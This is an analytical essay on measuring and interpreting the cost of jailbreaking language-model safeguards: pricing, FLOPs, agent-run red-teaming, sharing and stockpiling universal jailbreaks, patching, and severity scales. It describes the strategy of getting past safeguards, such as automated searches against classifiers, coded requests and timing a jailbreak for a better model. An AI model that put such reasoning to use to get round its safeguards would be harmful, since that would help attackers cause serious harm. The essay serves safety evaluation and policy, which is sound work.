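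A list of test requests can penalise a sensible model if some of the requests are acceptable to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published collection of 160 requests that were supposed to violate providers' policies. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and would be acceptable in two. A model that properly answers an acceptable request appears to break on the first call, while a model that refuses it appears strong.

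### Are rankings more stable than costs?

A ranking of defenses can be right even if every cost in it is wrong. If a new attack breaks every defense at a tenth of the previous cost, the order stays the same. Testers who defend relative rankings implicitly assume that new attacks will lower all costs by similar factors.

Some results support cost rankings. He et al. found the larger gpt-oss model harder to break than the smaller one with all 11 attacks they tested. Ehghaghi et al. found that three attacks ranked the four versions of Tulu 3 in the same order, although one version took about 20 times as much computation to break with GCG as with templates. If the orders were random, three attacks would agree on four models only once in 576 cases. The agreement is a little weaker than this suggests, because the estimates for the last two versions overlap under GCG. The order in FAR.AI's leaderboard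 also stayed the same under every change to the cost formula, but all those checks used the same 1,500 variants.

In other results, however, the ranking changes with the attack. SafeRL was harder to break than the original model when attacked with PAIR, but easier when attacked with GCG. In the table from *TRACE*, the TRACE defense beats five of the six other defenses under every attack, but none of the 15 pairs among those six keeps the same order under all seven attacks. Some of the reversals, such as 1.7 against 1.6, are small enough to be chance, but those between NBF and STAIR are far too large for that.

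Rankings seem most stable among closely related models and least stable among defenses that work in different ways, such as a filter and extra training. Developers choosing a defense usually have to compare different kinds. NBF's index varies 28-fold from one attack to another, so a twofold lead over a different kind of defense under a single attack is weak evidence. A lead that persists across several attack families, including attacks adapted to each defense, is much stronger evidence.

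## What happens to the figure when prices, models and attack tools change?

Even a ranking that holds under every attack can reverse when a provider changes its prices. Suppose breaking model A takes 2,000 queries at $0.02 each, or $40, and breaking model B takes 500 queries at $0.10 each, or $50. If B's provider cuts its price to $0.03 per query, breaking B costs $15 and the order reverses, although neither model's safeguards have changed and B still takes a quarter as many queries to break as A.

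### The attacker's bill

The full dollar cost of an attack is a list of quantities, each multiplied by its price:

cost = target tokens × token price
+ helper-model tokens × token price
+ judge tokens × token price
+ hardware hours × hourly rent
+ labour hours × hourly wage.

Stronger safeguards raise the quantities. The prices depend on competition, chips, wages and the provider's billing rules, none of which measures how well a model resists attack. A published figure may also cover only part of the list. For example, the leaderboard estimates of Timm and colleagues include only the target's tokens, one of the five items.

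### How fast prices fall

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost to reach a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. These estimates are imprecise. For graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5.

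*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, arrives at the same rough range. In its example, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a hard mathematics test in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

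If every cost in the leaderboard's $14,200 bound fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a tester who repeated the search in mid-2027 would report a bound between $1,420 and $2,840. This assumes a target as capable and well protected as the original.

But those rates apply to a buyer who can switch models. An attacker who wants to break one particular model pays that model's list price. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. Prices usually change when a new version comes out. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated August 31, lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the next version at $8 and $40. An attack that used the same number of tokens on 5.2 would cost 20% less, even if the safeguards were identical.

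Token prices for a class of models fall at an intermediate speed. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The table applies each trend to $1,000 of model fees measured in mid-2026.

| What the attacker buys | Cost in mid-2027 |
|---|---|
| The same proprietary model at an unchanged list price | $1,000 |
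| The same number of mid-tier tokens | $640 |
| The same number of economy tokens | $530 |
| The same capability from whichever model is cheapest | $100–200 |

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. A tester who measures each year's leading model could therefore see the cost of breaking it rise every year, even if attackers always needed the same number of attempts.

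### When better protection lowers the bill

A filter that stops a request before the model writes anything makes the attacker's failures cheaper. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it charged nothing for such refusals, according to the website longform.social. It now charges for some of them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request blocked on biological grounds costs the same as any other input, while one blocked on cyber grounds is still free. The company says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it does so only in categories where its filters rarely stop harmless requests.

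SpaceXAI's *Pricing* says that, in at least one of its APIs, the company charges five cents for each violation its system catches before the model starts to write. The table shows what 500 failed attempts would cost at list prices if each had 1,000 input tokens and any reply ran to 2,000 tokens.

| Target | Model writes a harmless reply | Filter blocks the request first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, cyber | $55 | $0 |
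| Claude Fable 5, biology | $55 | $5 |
| Grok 4.5 | $7 | $25 |

If a filter caught every cyber request to Fable 5, the attacker would get no answers and would not be charged. A tester who counted only model fees would then have to report that breaking the filter costs "more than $0", no matter how many attempts had failed.

Fees for blocked requests can make an automated search much more expensive. UK AISI spent about $330 on 660,000 queries, or a twentieth of a cent each, when it used its automated technique against Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of filters. At five cents each, the same queries would have cost $33,000, a hundred times as much. The fee would not make the filter any better at recognising harmful requests, but it could still deter attackers, who set off the filter far more often than ordinary customers do.

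A failed attack costs more when the model reasons at length before refusing. At Grok 4.5's output price of $6 per million tokens, a refusal that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs the attacker about six cents, and one that follows 1,000 tokens costs about 0.6 cents. The attacker's bill rises whether or not the extra reasoning helps the model recognise the attack. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more concisely than Sonnet 3.7. Such training lowers the measured cost of breaking a model even if the model refuses just as often.

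A provider can also raise its "cost to break" by charging more. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and planned to charge $3 from September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the company cancelled the increase three weeks beforehand. The increase would have made input tokens 50% more expensive, both for attacks on Sonnet 5 and for ordinary work.

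### What FLOPs leave in

Counting effort in FLOPs removes the effect of price changes, because an attack that takes 1,000 TFLOPs takes the same number after a price cut. But much of the fall in prices comes from models that do the same work with less computation, and that still affects the FLOP count.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They used open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because many companies can host them, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a roughly threefold annual gain from better algorithms, including better training data. (They divided by 1.43, for a 30% yearly fall in hardware prices. The estimate they cite is a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, or a factor of 1.3, which would put the algorithmic gain at about 3.5.) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares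 this result with a separate estimate for training, where the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, so the two estimates roughly agree.

Suppose a helper model uses 1,000 TFLOPs to write the prompts for an attack in mid-2026. At a threefold annual gain in efficiency, an equally skilful helper would need about 330 TFLOPs a year later. The 90% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so the helper could need from about 150 to 650 TFLOPs. A more skilful helper might also need fewer attempts, which would reduce the target model's computation.

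The attack method can improve too. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks, whereas earlier automated methods kept the program fixed and searched only for better prompts. The agent can therefore find techniques that the original program could not have produced under any settings. If one of them needs a tenth of the computation, last year's FLOP and dollar figures are both ten times too high.

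FLOPs are still the better record of a particular test. Anyone who reruns the same attack on the same open-weight model in 2030 should get about the same number, apart from the effects of chance. Query counts also have this advantage, but no one can use either unit to predict what a future attacker will need.

### Labour turns into tokens

Labour ought to be the most stable part of the cost, since wages don't fall 5- or 10-fold a year. It may become less stable, though, because AI agents are starting to do some of the work.

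Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and reports the results. They say this cuts preparation from weeks to hours. In their demonstration, the agent succeeded in about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout without anyone writing code. *AutoRISE* requires no human labelling, and its agent needs only paid access to models, not its own specialised hardware.

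This evidence comes from the tools' developers, and in Dreadnode's case the time saved is mostly in assembling tests. Llama Scout is also an open-weight model, so breaking it doesn't show that an agent could replace the expert who spent seven hours on a well-defended model. UK AISI's $330 search is stronger evidence, because its target was one of the hardest public systems to break. $330 would pay for about 100 minutes of an expert's time at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. That comparison leaves out the work of inventing the technique, which UK AISI had to do only once.

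When an agent replaces an hour of human labour, the attacker pays for tokens instead of wages, and tokens get cheaper every year. The invented bill below shows how much this could matter if the target's list price stays the same, helper and judge models become 5 to 10 times cheaper, and hardware improves 1.3-fold.

| Item | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027, same labour | Mid-2027, with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
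| Target tokens | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Helper and judge tokens | $500 | $50–100 | $50–100 |
| Hardware | $200 | $150 | $150 |
| Labour at $100 an hour | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Agent's tokens | – | – | $100 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,500–1,550 | $700–750 |

Falling prices alone reduce this bill by about a quarter. Replacing nine of the ten hours of labour brings the reduction to almost two-thirds.

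Attackers may soon be able to run such an agent without relying on a closed provider. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. This lag is only a rough guide to when capable attack agents will be available for download, because hacking and writing jailbreaks are different skills.

The total does not have to fall, because developers can run the same agents against their own models and block the attacks they find, which would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. A cost figure from before these tools existed is a poor guide to the cost afterwards, which could be higher or lower.

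### A fixed basket of attacks

A consumer price index follows the cost of a fixed basket of goods because people's spending also changes for reasons other than prices. Testers could similarly use a fixed set of attacks, requests and judges, and record quantities separately from prices.

Model B took 500 queries to break at $0.10 each, for a total of $50. Suppose that its successor takes 1,500 queries, but the price has fallen to $0.03 per query. Breaking the successor costs $45, which is 10% less, even though it takes three times as many queries. Reporting the cost at constant prices would show the improvement, because at $0.10 per query the successor would cost $150 to break.

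Attackers, like shoppers, switch to whatever has become cheaper, so repricing a fixed basket can understate how much their costs have fallen. Suppose that breaking a model by repeated sampling costs $100 in target tokens and $20 in judge tokens, while a rewriting attack costs $30 in target tokens and $200 in helper and judge tokens. The attacker chooses repeated sampling, which costs $120 rather than $230. If helper and judge prices then fall tenfold, repeated sampling costs $102 and the rewriting attack costs $50. A tester who reprices only repeated sampling reports a 15% fall, although an attacker who switches spends 58% less.

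Testers therefore need to publish two figures. The cost of the fixed basket of attacks at constant prices shows whether safeguards have improved. The cost of the cheapest known attack at today's prices, including attacks invented since the basket was fixed, is closer to what an attacker would pay.

The basket also needs updating as developers learn to block the attacks in it. When testers add an attack, they should run it on both the old model and the new one, so that the old and new series overlap. They have to do this while the provider still offers the old model.

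### What to write down

A later reader can recompute a cost only if the original report states the quantities and prices separately. The following list gives the details the report needs to include.

| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact model version, test dates, reasoning level, output limit and active safeguards |
| Attack | Version of the code, settings, list of requests and stopping rule |
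| Results | Attempts, successes and requests blocked before any reply |
| Tokens | Input, cached input and output, including reasoning, for the target, helper and judge separately |
| Judge | Model version, instructions and error rates |
| Prices | Dated price list, type of service and charges for blocked requests |
| Hardware and labour | Type of chip and hours used; people's hours, experience and tools |

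The price of a model can depend on the type of service. Anthropic's August price list halves the price of Claude Fable 5 for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests at once and don't need immediate answers, and adds 10% for processing only in the United States. Testers with a fixed list of prompts could pay the batch price, but an adaptive attacker would usually have to pay the standard price because they can't wait hours for each answer.

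Reporting input and output tokens separately matters even more. Suppose an attack on Fable 5 used 20 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. It would cost $450 at the standard price, $225 at the batch price and $360 at the prices of Fable 5.2. A reader who knew only the total, 25 million tokens, could tell only that the standard cost was between $250 and $1,250.

Timm and colleagues report much of what is on this list, including the weeks of testing, model versions, reasoning levels, output limits and the judge (GPT-5.4-mini). Their cost appendix gives the full formula but not the token counts or prices used in it, so an outsider can't update the $14,200 bound or check why it is the same for every model.

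A report that gives a cost-to-break figure should print the prices it used, not just link to the provider's price page. Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct past prices from copies in the Internet Archive, many of which failed to load, and they found no record of past prices for cached tokens. They urge evaluators to publish price and resource data with their results.

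## When does a high cost keep attackers away?

Deterrence depends on the comparison that Schechter made for thieves, between what a break costs and what it is worth. In its simplest version, an attacker goes ahead only if

value of the break > cost of the break.

A fraudster attacks for profit, so a cost above the expected profit removes the reason to attack. A terrorist group may value a weapon far above any price a safeguard could impose. Cost stops such a group only if it exceeds what the group can raise.

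Alternatives also limit what an attacker will pay. Someone who can get the same help from a hired expert or another model for $200 has no reason to spend $5,000 on breaking this model's safeguard. The attacker will then go elsewhere and still get the help.

### One search, many uses

The cost of a universal jailbreak has two parts. Let F be the one-off cost of finding it, c the cost of each use and n the number of uses. The average cost per use is

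F/n + c.

If an attacker spends $400 finding a way past a safeguard and uses it 1,000 times, with 5 cents in model fees each time, each use costs 45 cents. An attacker who wants a single answer pays $400.05. The same safeguard may therefore deter a curious student with one question but not a fraudster who earns a dollar from each of 1,000 uses.

Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per use further. If the finder passes it to 49 people and all 50 use it 1,000 times each, the search adds less than a cent to each use. The recipients pay nothing for the search, so the cost to first break is irrelevant to them. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which would spread the cost of learning in the same way.

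A seller could even profit from a search that no single user would fund. Suppose the search costs $10,000 and no user would pay more than $400 for the result. A seller who finds 30 buyers at that price takes in $12,000, for a profit of $2,000.

Patching works against the attacker because it limits the number of uses. If each use has a chance d of getting the jailbreak blocked, n averages 1/d, as it did for Schechter and Smith's thieves, and the long-run cost per use is

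dF + c.

If a search costs $400, the first term is $0.40 when one use in 1,000 exposes the jailbreak, $4 when one in 100 does, and $40 when one in ten does. Detecting jailbreaks ten times as often therefore raises this part of the attacker's cost as much as making them ten times as expensive to find. Sharing a jailbreak also has a drawback for attackers, because each extra user adds to the risk of exposure.

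The formula assumes that the attacker has to start again after each patch. Timm and colleagues expect providers to block widely circulated prompts, but for their own tests they wrote new prompts that adapt the same ideas. A second search that starts from the same idea may cost much less than the first.

Patching also depends on the provider learning about the jailbreak. According to an AI Frontiers article by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Rich Barton-Cooper, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered researchers any concrete way to report one. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong remedy because jailbreaks need long-term work. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because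 some methods let a developer block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Confidentiality agreements can slow patching, because a researcher who reports a jailbreak through one company's bounty programme may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some developers also leave known weaknesses unpatched, as DeepSeek did with the public jailbreak in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*.

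### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker who expects a jailbreak to last may do better by waiting. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) models this choice with two quantities. One is the jailbreak's half-life, h, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The other is τ, the time it takes for model capabilities to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so that it is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is then

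U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor falls as the attacker waits and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or about 1.44h − τ,

and the attacker should use the jailbreak at once if this is negative. For τ, the essay takes 4.3 months from METR, a research group that tracks how long a task AI models can complete. The table applies the formula to four half-lives.

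| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

Waiting can therefore make a search worthwhile even when using the jailbreak on today's models would earn less than the search costs. If a jailbreak costs $400 to find and would earn $300 now, an attacker who can't wait has no reason to look for it. If the attacker can wait and the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, its expected value rises to about $570.

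The essay concludes that public attacks may make current safeguards look stronger than they are, because the strongest attackers are holding back. It calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups stockpile attacks, but gives no direct evidence of this. It compares these attacks to undisclosed software flaws, which by one estimate last for a median of about five years.

The model probably overstates the delay for many attackers because it leaves out the chance that they are arrested or need money soon. Suppose the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months and the attacker's group also has a 50% chance of breaking up each year. The combined half-life is six months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4. Attackers can also use a jailbreak sparingly now and keep it for later. However, an unused jailbreak is harder to discover, so its half-life in storage may be longer than that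 of jailbreaks researchers can observe.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A wrong answer has little value to an attacker. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then used eight jailbreaks to make the models answer five sets of these questions, and graded the answers. Accuracy fell consistently, and in mathematics by as much as 92%.

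If accuracy falls by 92%, an attacker needs 12.5 times as many answers to get the same number of correct ones. The problem is worse for an attacker who can't tell which answers are correct, since testing a wrong one may take weeks or be dangerous.

Newer and more capable models lose much less of their capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. The researchers used five multiple-choice science tests as a stand-in for dangerous biological work. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

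When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Weaker models lose more partly because many jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which a weak model may fail to decipher. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

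The 92% figure is the largest loss in one study and the 7.7% figure is an average from another, so they aren't directly comparable. The losses behind that average ranged from almost nothing to 25% for Opus 4.6, depending on the test. Losses were generally larger on tests that needed more reasoning, but five tests are too few to establish a pattern.

Multiple-choice scores can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options, so a fall from 75% to 65% is a 13% loss of accuracy but removes a fifth of the score above chance. Small losses can add up over a long task. A model that gets each step of a ten-step plan right 95% of the time gets all ten right 60% of the time. Reducing its accuracy on each step by 7.7% lowers that to 27%. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, using a version of Opus 4.6 without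 refusal training.

But an attacker may be able to choose a jailbreak that reduces the model's capability less than average. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable. I think that advice is sound even for long tasks, where there is less evidence, because what matters is the loss from the best jailbreak available to the attacker.

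### The cost of carrying out the harm

Someone with a correct answer still has to act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose rating a model's response by

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out.

They assume the probability falls as the act requires more expertise, equipment and time and carries more legal risk. A language model scored severity and "execution cost", which covers these four factors, on short scales, and people checked its cost scores.

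The results suggest that safeguards are weakest where acting on the answer is easiest. At a medium severity of 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful help on 34.4% of requests with the lowest execution cost and on none of those with the highest. Requests in two large collections of real conversations also had low execution costs, while standard test sets contained requests with higher execution costs. A success rate from such a test set may therefore be a poor estimate of the success rate for the harmful requests that people make most often.

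Chen and colleagues see this pattern as a failure of calibration, but part of it may be reasonable. Information about easy acts is often widely available, so a model that provides it gives the user less new ability. Their severity scale also compresses the most important differences. For example, if act X has a severity of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and act Y has a severity of 2 and a 1-in-10 chance, multiplying severity by probability gives X a score of 0.005 and Y a score of 0.2, so Y ranks higher. But if X would kill 100,000 people and Y would kill one, X has more expected deaths, at 100 compared with 0.1 for Y.

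How much the cost of a jailbreak deters attackers also depends on what the rest of the attack costs. If a weapons project needs $50,000 of equipment, a $400 jailbreak adds less than 1% to the budget. For a scam that needs only a laptop, the same $400 may be most of the cost. Making jailbreaks more expensive is therefore likely to deter more scams than weapons projects. Against a weapons project, a safeguard is useful mainly if the group can't get past it at all or is caught trying.

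### The cheapest model that can do the job

An attacker who can choose among models pays the lowest cost for one that is capable enough. The following three models are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | $20,000 |
| Q | 80 | $3,000 |
| R | 60 | $100 |

An attacker whose task needs a score of 50 pays $100, because R can do it. The cost rises to $3,000 for a task that needs 75 and $20,000 for one that needs 85. The average is $7,700, but none of these attackers would pay close to that amount.

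The costs can change even if P's safeguards stay the same. If Q's successor scores 90 and is no harder to break than Q, the cost of the most demanding task falls from $20,000 to $3,000. Jailbreaking can also reduce a model's ability. If it lowers P's score by 10%, to 81, none of the three models can do a task that needs 85.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". By the leaderboard's estimates for chemical requests, breaking Grok costs $102, and an attacker whose task is within Grok's abilities gains nothing from trying the other models. Improving Grok alone could raise the attacker's cost to at most $307, because Gemini would then be the cheapest model to break.

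Attackers can also choose older versions of a model. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. That improvement doesn't make an attacker's task harder while Grok 4.3 remains on sale. Providers can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The subtitle is too strong for tasks that only the best models can do, because the safeguards on those models set the cost until a less protected model catches up. Given the lag that Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models in cyber capabilities, strong safeguards on a leading model may give defenders about half a year to repair software before attackers get the same help elsewhere.

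Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes this comparison with the alternatives. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The scale rates the jailbreak as severe if the model finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, but gives it the lowest rating today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

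### From effort to estimated risk

Developers could use effort figures in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a hypothetical developer. The developer pays red-teamers to attack the safeguards and estimates the effort needed to evade them. It then enters the estimate into a model of how many people would attempt misuse, how far the safeguards would discourage them and how much harm would follow. By updating the estimate after release, the developer can see when risk is rising and respond.

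Suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a model, some willing to keep trying longer than others. Each has a constant chance of success per hour. The table shows the expected number of breaks if success takes an average of 20 hours, and if better safeguards raise that average to 200 hours.

| Gives up after | People | Breaks at 20 hours | Breaks at 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 3 | 0.3 |
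| 10 hours | 30 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 5.7 |

Making the model ten times as hard to break cuts the number of breaks by 77%. If one break in 100 leads to an attack, the expected rate of attacks falls from about one every four years to one every 18 years. The ten most persistent people account for 40% of the breaks before the change and 69% after it.

Those ten people are also the ones the developer knows least about. If they would work for 1,000 hours instead of 100, the total with better safeguards roughly doubles, to 11.7 breaks. A red team can measure how hard a model is to break, but not how long terrorists would keep trying. The example also assumes that the attackers work separately. If one of them shared a universal jailbreak, everyone else could succeed in minutes.

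Assumptions about the quality of jailbroken answers can distort the risk estimate even more. A developer who assumed that every jailbreak removed 92% of a model's ability might multiply the estimated risk by 0.08. If the true loss were 7.7%, the correct multiplier would be 0.923, and the developer's estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 11.

### A minimum standard instead of a price

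FAR.AI avoids having to predict attackers' behavior by using a less demanding standard. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard, applies to mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. A model meets it if no jailbreak from a defined set of common ones, alone or in easily found combinations, can reliably get the model to give usable help. The standard has no dollar threshold, although the leaderboard also publishes costs.

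Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to say how much security is enough, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. A minimum standard is easier to justify because several developers already use publicly described defenses that stop these jailbreaks, so a developer whose model fails could have done better. The recommended defenses include separate filters for inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning, so that an attack has to get past more than one defense. Like the leaderboard's tests, the first version of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks.

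Defining the standard by a list of attacks rather than by price means a provider can't pass by charging more for each call. But a developer could train a model to resist the listed attacks without making it much harder to break in other ways, so FAR.AI plans to expand the list over time.

The standard also addresses the problem of the weakest model, because it is meant to raise the lowest cost in the market as well as the best score. This works only if every provider with a capable enough model adopts it. A provider that doesn't adopt it can serve all the attackers the others turn away.

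### Adding effort to severity

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for individual jailbreaks in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating takes into account how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. The system resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. The attacker's effort is therefore one part of a jailbreak's severity rating, alongside what the jailbreak achieves.

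Anthropic's earlier draft scale also includes a score for ease of discovery. Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

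In the deterrence inequality, a high enough cost outweighs any value, so a jailbreak that is hard enough to find poses no threat. Anthropic's scale adds its scores instead, so such a jailbreak gets zero for ease of discovery but keeps all its points for capability and breadth. Adding is the safer rule once someone has found the jailbreak, because the finder has already done the searching and can easily share the result.

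A shared scale would also make it harder for companies to play down reports of jailbreaks. AI Frontiers criticises developers for grading the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by unpublished rules, and notes that a jailbreak one company puts in its most serious category may barely concern another. It proposes that an independent organisation grade each report and pass it to every affected company.

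### Is a few thousand dollars enough?

Supporters of cost thresholds can point out that many attackers have little money, skill or patience. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone actors who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings. Such a person may give up after an afternoon of refusals. In Gray Swan's November contest, almost three-quarters of the entrants failed to break any model, although they had volunteered to try. A threshold also gives a developer something to test against before release, unlike a general promise of "strong safeguards".

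The objection is that these sums are trivial compared with the worst possible harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. If each break has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million per break, about 70 times the leaderboard's $14,200. The attacker doesn't pay for that damage, so the inequality doesn't make the price of a break rise with the harm it could do.

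Raising the cost of an attack helps only if it excludes some of the people who would otherwise attack. An increase from $100 to $14,200 may exclude most lone attackers, but it would not stop an organisation that can already pay for a laboratory and staff. For this kind of threat, a low cost strongly suggests that safeguards are inadequate, but a high cost is only weak evidence that they are adequate.

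Some of the resources an attacker needs are harder to buy than model access. A terrorist group could easily afford the $330 that UK AISI spent on its automated search against Anthropic's filters. It would have more trouble sending 660,000 suspicious queries without the provider noticing, closing the group's accounts and perhaps calling the police.
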